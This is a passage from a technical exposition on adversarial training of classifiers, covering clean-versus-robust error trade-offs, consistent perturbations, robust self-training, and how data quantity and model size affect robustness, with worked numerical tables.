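Let the ground truth have weights (1, 0.2, 1.2). The third weight doesn't affect the errors below, but the value 1.2 makes the example easy to interpret. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1.2. Many weight vectors fit this one point, and the training method picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1.2). Suppose x1 has variance 1 and x2 has variance 10. The model is off by 1 on the first weight and by 0.2 on the second, so its clean error is

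1 × 1² + 10 × 0.2² = 1.40.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0). Its correct answer is also 1.2, so it is a consistent, though large, perturbation of the training input. The first two weights must now add up to 1.2, and the shortest solution splits the total evenly, giving (0.6, 0.6, 1.2). Both weights are off by 0.4, and the clean error is

1 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.4² = 1.76.

The new example improved the first weight but worsened the second, and errors on the second cost ten times as much because x2 varies so much more. Other additions, all correctly labelled, give different results:

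| Added inputs | Fitted weights | Clean error, variances 1 and 10 | Clean error, variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1.2) | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 1.2) | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1.2) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Both | (1, 0.2, 1.2) | 0 | 0 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data can't raise clean error in this kind of regression under any of three conditions, which the table illustrates: the inputs vary equally in every direction, a single added point lies along one of the data's principal directions, or the examples together determine all the weights. Extra data can raise clean error because, when the data don't determine all the weights, the regression chooses the shortest weight vector that fits. That choice treats all coordinates alike, even though errors in some coordinates affect clean error more than others.

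### Using unlabelled data to reduce the damage

*Robust self-training* uses ordinary unlabelled inputs, which reveal which coordinates vary most, to correct the problem. It first trains a standard model on the labelled data and uses that model to label a large set of these inputs. It then trains a second model adversarially on both sets.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the perturbation (1, 1, −1) is allowed at every input. A model that resists it must still have first and second weights that add up to 1.2. Among such models, robust self-training picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs stay closest to the standard model's. Putting weight on x2 changes those predictions a lot, so the method puts little there. The resulting weights are about (1.09, 0.11, 1.2), with a clean error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless regression with unlimited unlabelled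 data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model it starts from, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

They also tested it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
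| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy, but clean accuracy stayed below that of standard training, so the guarantee from linear regression did not fully hold. Another method that used the same unlabelled images reached only 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy, so the images alone don't explain the gain.

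Adversarial training with rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts did not reduce clean accuracy. It reached 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for standard training, and robust self-training raised this to 95.8%. These transformations almost always keep the label of a photograph, but they also differ from ℓ∞ perturbations in other ways, so label changes may not explain the difference in results.

Robust self-training depends on labels from the standard model. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains detectors of unusual events in video, argues that wrong machine-made labels do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. If a label wrongly marks a normal clip as unusual, for example, adversarial training exaggerates the clip's normal characteristics while still teaching the detector to call it unusual. A standard model with 95% accuracy makes few labelling mistakes on inputs like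 its training data, but may make many more on unlabelled images from elsewhere.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to having too little data. Tsipras and colleagues describe a task in which no amount of data removes it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x1, equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d other features is normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny. Each of these features predicts y only weakly on its own, but with η = 3/√d their average predicts y with over 99% accuracy.

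An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together the features indicate the wrong label. With 10,000 weak features, the shift is only 0.06 per feature. A classifier must use the weak features to exceed 95% clean accuracy, which makes it vulnerable to this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error c has a robust accuracy of at most 19c, so 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%. A classifier that uses only x1 has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

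Whether this is a trade-off under consistent attacks depends on the ground truth. Suppose the ground truth is the probability of each label given all the features. Before the attack, the weak features typically favour y by a factor of e¹⁸, and x1 multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of one label or the other. After the attack, the weak features favour −y by the same factor, far more than x1 can offset, so the more likely label has changed for about 99% of inputs. A classifier that changes its prediction accordingly gives the best available answer for the altered input. Clarysse and colleagues therefore place this result among those where the perturbations are inconsistent or the classes overlap.

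But the trade-off is real if the purpose is to recover the original y, as with the smudged postcode, or if people set the standard for robustness and ignore the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something like this may happen on benchmarks where models sometimes beat people, possibly by using brittle features that people don't notice. A person who used only x1 would never change an answer under this attack, but would disagree with the recorded label 5% of the time. A model trained to be robust in the same way would lose those 5 points of measured accuracy but still match the person every time.

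The theorem shows that some distributions have this trade-off, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* presents it the same way. The theorem doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is one of them. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training helped clean accuracy when training data were scarce and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew.

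The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite independent theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the loss first grows with more data and then disappears. When the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the loss persists even with infinite data.

### Attacks that weaken the evidence

The consistent perturbations of Donhauser and colleagues move only irrelevant coordinates. Clarysse and colleagues study the opposite case, *directed attacks*, which move an input straight toward the true boundary but stop before reaching it. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign hides part of what identifies it, but it is still a stop sign. Directed attacks preserve the label but change the target score, so they don't meet the strict definition used by Vilucchio and colleagues.

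Training against directed attacks can raise the very error it is meant to lower. In the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues, the informative coordinate is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the remaining 999 coordinates are standard normal noise. There are 50 training examples. An attacker with a budget of 4.5 can bring the informative coordinate down to 1.5 in size, but can't change its sign. Taking a middle value for the one random quantity in their formula gives these approximate errors:

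| Training | Clean error | Robust error at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nearly 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial, budget 4.5 | 2% | 31% |

In adversarial training, the informative coordinate of each training example is only 1.5 in size. With so few examples in so many dimensions, accidental patterns in the noise also separate the two classes, and the classifier relies on those instead. It becomes less sensitive to the attacked coordinate, which is the only one that carries information about the class. Clarysse and colleagues prove that whenever there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, robust error in this model rises steadily with the training budget.

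They found the same reversal with images. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black masks of 2 × 2 pixels gave a higher robust error under those masks than standard training did. On photographs of water birds and land birds, training against changes in the bird's lighting also raised robust error when there were fewer than 200 images. Early stopping did not prevent the harm, and theory and experiment both indicated that a weaker attack during training would do less harm than an exact one. With enough images, adversarial training lowered robust error in both cases.

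## How the amount of data and the size of the model matter

In experiments by Clarysse and colleagues, adversarial training did harm when examples were scarce and helped when they were plentiful. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the inputs, because more dimensions mean more weights to learn. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore let the number of training examples n and the number of dimensions d grow together, keeping the ratio α = n/d fixed. A linear model would eventually find the ground truth if only n grew, and would learn almost nothing if only d grew. With α fixed, the model stays partly right as n and d grow.

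### Two numbers that describe a trained model

Two training sets of the same size lead to different weight vectors, but in high dimensions some averages over the weights come out almost the same every time. For a linear model, two of them determine all the error measures. The ground truth's weight vector w* has length √d and the inputs have length close to 1, so the target score has variance 1. Then

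τ = ‖ŵ‖₂²/d and m = (w*·ŵ)/d.

The first number, τ, is the squared length of the model's weight vector per dimension, which equals the variance of the model's score. The second, m, is the overlap between the model and the ground truth, which equals the covariance of their scores. The cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is m/√τ, so m equals the cosine only when τ = 1. Both numbers depend on α and on the loss, ridge penalty and attack used in training. Solving a small system of equations gives both numbers without training a model.

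By Pythagoras, τ splits into m², which comes from the part of the model's weights that points along the ground truth, and τ − m², which comes from the irrelevant part. A consistent attacker can exploit only the irrelevant part, while an unrestricted attacker can exploit both. Theorem 3.12 of Vilucchio and colleagues expresses this for models whose training attacks, if any, have an ℓ2 budget:

consistent robust error = P( sign(z₁)·z₂ < ε̃ · k · √(τ − m²) )

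robust error = P( sign(z₁)·z₂ < ε̃ · k · √τ )

Here z₁ is the target score, z₂ is the model's score, and ε̃ is the budget after rescaling for the dimension. The product sign(z₁)·z₂ is positive when the model is right, so an attack succeeds if it pushes the product below zero. The constant k is 1 for attacks limited in ℓ2 norm and about 0.80 for attacks limited in ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ attacks are weaker because at ε̃ = 1 they can change each coordinate by at most 1/d. The resulting perturbation has ℓ2 length at most 1/√d, and the ℓ2 attacker may use any perturbation up to that length.

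In one example, τ is 31.8 and m is 3.88. The model's weight vector is then about 46 degrees from the ground truth's, and its clean error is about 26%. The irrelevant part of the weights gives √(τ − m²) ≈ 4.1, compared with √τ ≈ 5.6 for all the weights, so a consistent attacker can shift the score about 73% as far as an unrestricted one. Doubling all the model's weights would double both of these values and the scores, so the errors would not change because only the angle between the two weight vectors matters.

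### More data

More data brings the model closer to the ground truth. The next table uses the two formulas to show how each error changes as the cosine rises, for ℓ2 attacks with ε̃ = 1.

| Cosine between model and ground truth | Clean error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
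| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

With no useful data, m is zero and the whole weight vector is irrelevant, so consistent and unrestricted attacks do equal damage. As the cosine rises, consistent robust error falls to zero, but robust error levels off at 0.68, the value for a perfect model. Between cosines of 0.9 and 0.99, consistent robust error drops by two-thirds while robust error barely changes, so someone tracking only robust error would wrongly conclude that more data had stopped helping.

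Vilucchio and colleagues find the same pattern when they plot the errors of trained models against α. All the measures fall as α grows, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and consistent robust error falls faster than robust error from the same starting point. The table suggests, though, that consistent boundary error can rise slightly at first, from 0.34 to 0.36 here, because there are more correct answers for an attack to flip.

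These formulas treat all input directions alike. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use the same limit but allow the directions to differ. They point out that earlier models could not reproduce the performance differences between adversarially trained classifiers when data are plentiful. In their model, some directions can be defended without losing accuracy, so the value of defending a classifier depends on more than the amount of data.

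### Hidden causes and visible features

In the linear model above, the number of weights equals the dimension of the input, so nobody can enlarge the model without also changing the task. To separate the two, Vilucchio and colleagues use a *latent variable model*. Each example starts with d hidden causes, z, and the ground truth assigns the label from the score w*·z. The learner never sees z. It sees p features,

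x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix that turns causes into features, and u is random noise. The learner fits one weight per feature, so p is the size of the model.

In a loose analogy with handwritten digits, the causes might include the slant and thickness of the strokes, and the features are measurements of the page. The attacker in this analysis changes the causes by a perturbation δ, which changes the learner's features by Fδ. The perturbation is consistent if w*·δ = 0.

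If there are more features than causes, the attacker can't produce every possible change in the features. Suppose the label is the sign of z₁, and the learner sees three features: z₁ plus noise, z₂ plus noise, and noise alone. All the causes and noises are independent standard normal variables. A consistent attacker can move only z₂, and so only the second feature. With an ℓ2 budget of 1:

| Model's weights | Clean error | Consistent attack exists |
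|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 33% | 38% |
| (1, 1, 1) | 35% | 35% |

The weight on the third feature spreads out the model's scores, so fewer inputs lie close to its boundary, and the attacker can't exploit that weight. The weight also makes the model slightly less accurate, but the loss can be small when there are many features with little noise on each. Vilucchio and colleagues connect this to *benign overfitting*, where a model fits its training data exactly, noise included, and still predicts well.

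Earlier mathematical results show that, in the high-dimensional limit, training on the latent variable model's features is equivalent to training a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Researchers call this a *random features model*, and p corresponds to the width of the network.

### What a larger model changes

Vilucchio and colleagues trained models of different sizes, choosing the best ridge penalty and training attack for each setting. As the number of features grew over the plotted range, consistent boundary error and robust error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly; consistent robust error fell, and it fell faster with more data. The error curves for different sizes crossed, so the best size depended on the amount of data.

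It may seem odd that one consistent measure rises while the other falls, but the two differ by exactly the clean error, so clean error must have fallen by more than boundary error rose. With invented numbers:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Consistent boundary error | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Consistent robust error | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Share of correct answers that attacks spoil | 29% | 31% |

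If the attacker can always use a consistent attack, the large model is better because it ends up wrong on fewer inputs. Attacks also turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones, but much of that increase comes from its having more correct answers to begin with. If attacks had changed 29% of the large model's correct answers, as they did for the small model, its boundary error would already have been 0.23. So a rise in consistent boundary error doesn't by itself show that a model's correct answers have become more vulnerable to attack.

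Robust error can rise with size for a different reason. It also includes the remainder, which is the inputs that only a score-changing perturbation can cause the model to misclassify. If consistent robust error falls and robust error doesn't, the remainder must have grown, and some of the attacks that increased it may change the true label.

### The extreme limit

Proposition 4.11 of Vilucchio and colleagues covers models with vastly more features than examples, assuming logistic loss, noiseless labels, and ℓ2 attacks in both training and testing. Both trends reverse in this setting, with consistent robust error rising and consistent boundary error falling as the number of features grows. In the limit, consistent robust error approaches Φ(ε̃) and consistent boundary error approaches Φ(ε̃) − 1/2. At ε̃ = 1 these limits are 0.84 and 0.34, as in the first row of the table on data, where the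 model has learned nothing.

The difference between the two limits is the clean error, so the proposition implies that a sufficiently large model does no better than guessing. That would explain why boundary error falls, but it is surprising for this set-up. When p is larger than d, each of the d informative features combines one cause, with variance 1/d, and noise, with variance 1/p. Adding features therefore makes the informative ones less noisy. At 16 features per cause, the signal in each informative feature has 16 times the variance of the noise, and the number of examples per cause is still α.

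Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, give another reason for caution. In their plots of a random features model for regression without an attacker, test error is lowest when the model is infinitely large. Their task is different, so this doesn't refute the proposition, but the reversal should be tested in simulations with very large p before anyone relies on it. The results over the plotted range are better supported, because simulations accompany the formulas there.

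In an earlier abstract, still shown on ICML's conference page, Vilucchio and colleagues wrote that vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations grows as models become more overparameterized. This is true of consistent boundary error over the plotted range, but not of consistent robust error. In the revised version of the paper, they conclude that the effect depends on the measure and the model's size, and they warn against treating overparameterization as inherently harmful.

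### Checks on images and a neural network

Vilucchio and colleagues tested the size results on two pairs of image classes: 0s and 1s from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They turned each image into 784 random features, the cosines and sines of 392 random combinations of its pixels. To have a known ground truth for judging the attacks, they trained a linear classifier, the "teacher", on those features and treated its outputs, rather than the datasets' labels, as the true labels. A second classifier, the "student", saw a transformed and noisy version of the features and learned from the teacher's labels with adversarial training. The test used 1,000 images and ten repetitions.

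Consistent boundary error rose with the number of features on both datasets. The trend in consistent robust error was less stable, rising or falling depending on the amount of data. The results don't require Gaussian inputs, but they haven't been tested on labels given by people, because the experiment uses a linear teacher. The attack also changes the derived features rather than the pixels, so an altered point may not correspond to any image.

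In the neural network experiment, Vilucchio and colleagues kept the synthetic data but replaced the linear learner with a two-layer network and trained all its weights. The network had 256 hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The data had 1,000 hidden causes, between 1,000 and 16,000 features, and 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 examples. For each network, they searched for consistent attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 on the causes, and averaged the results over ten runs.

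Robust error and consistent boundary error rose with the number of features, while consistent robust error fell. The fall must again come from lower clean error. This is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to linear learners.

In this experiment, however, the model grew because its input grew. The hidden layer stayed at 256 units while the number of first-layer weights rose from 256,000 to about 4.1 million, and the informative features became less noisy as more features were added. A developer deciding whether to use a larger network usually has a fixed set of images. Widening the network adds weights but no new measurements, so clean error may improve less.

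### Other findings on size

In the random features model of Hassani and Javanmard, the inputs stay the same while the number of random features, N, grows. The correct answer is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the attacker may move the input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. Hassani and Javanmard derive the exact error of the adversarially trained model when the number of examples, the dimension and N grow in proportion. They find that large models are generally less robust. Without noise and with ε up to 0.5, the best model has somewhat more features than examples, and adding more makes it worse.

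With ε of 1 or more, they report something stranger. At every size, the adversarially trained model has a higher error under attack than a model that always outputs zero. They call this somewhat surprising, but the error measure goes a long way towards explaining it. It places no condition on the ground truth, so an attacker may change the correct answer. Suppose the noise has variance 0.5 and ε is 1, and compare the model that always outputs zero with one that knows the true rule:

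| Model | Squared error, unrestricted attack | Squared error, consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| The true rule | 2.63 | 0.50 |

As in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating labels, the unrestricted measure favours the model that ignores its input. A larger error at this budget is therefore little evidence that large models have faults. At ε = 0.1 the objection is much weaker, since the true rule scores 0.62, well below 1.50. Yet size can still do harm there, as in one of the plots with 100 examples per dimension, where error under attack rises with N over the entire range. These curves don't show how much of the rise would remain under consistent attacks.

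Hassani and Javanmard also describe findings that seem to conflict. Donhauser and colleagues, among others, showed that larger linear models have higher robust error after adversarial training, in line with their account of robust overfitting. But some theorems show that only a large model can fit its training data exactly and still vary smoothly. If a model with N parameters fits n examples in d dimensions exactly, its steepest slope is at least of order √(nd/N), so quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound. These results are compatible because a robust model doesn't have to fit its training data exactly, and a smaller model that misses some training points can also be smooth.

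Experiments on wide neural networks come closest to showing the split between clean and boundary error. According to Hassani and Javanmard, wider networks made fewer ordinary mistakes, but their outputs were often less stable under perturbation. Whether robustness improves overall depends on which change is larger. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that differences between measures and regimes may explain contradictory observations about large networks, and cite a 2024 overview by Chen and colleagues. This is plausible, but confirming it would require reanalyzing the earlier experiments with clean error and attack damage reported separately.

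None of these models accounts for attacked photographs that no longer match their labels, like those Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. As networks grow, these images can make up a larger share of the robust error, so the curve can flatten even while the networks keep improving on the other images.

The theory also leaves out *feature learning*, the process by which a network adjusts its early layers to the task. In a random features model the first layer is fixed, so a larger model gets more random combinations of the input but can't learn better ones. A network that learns its features could learn to ignore irrelevant causes, or it could pick up misleading clues like the pixel counts that predict 8s in MNIST. The ReLU network did learn its first layer, but on Gaussian causes with a linear ground truth, where there were no such clues.
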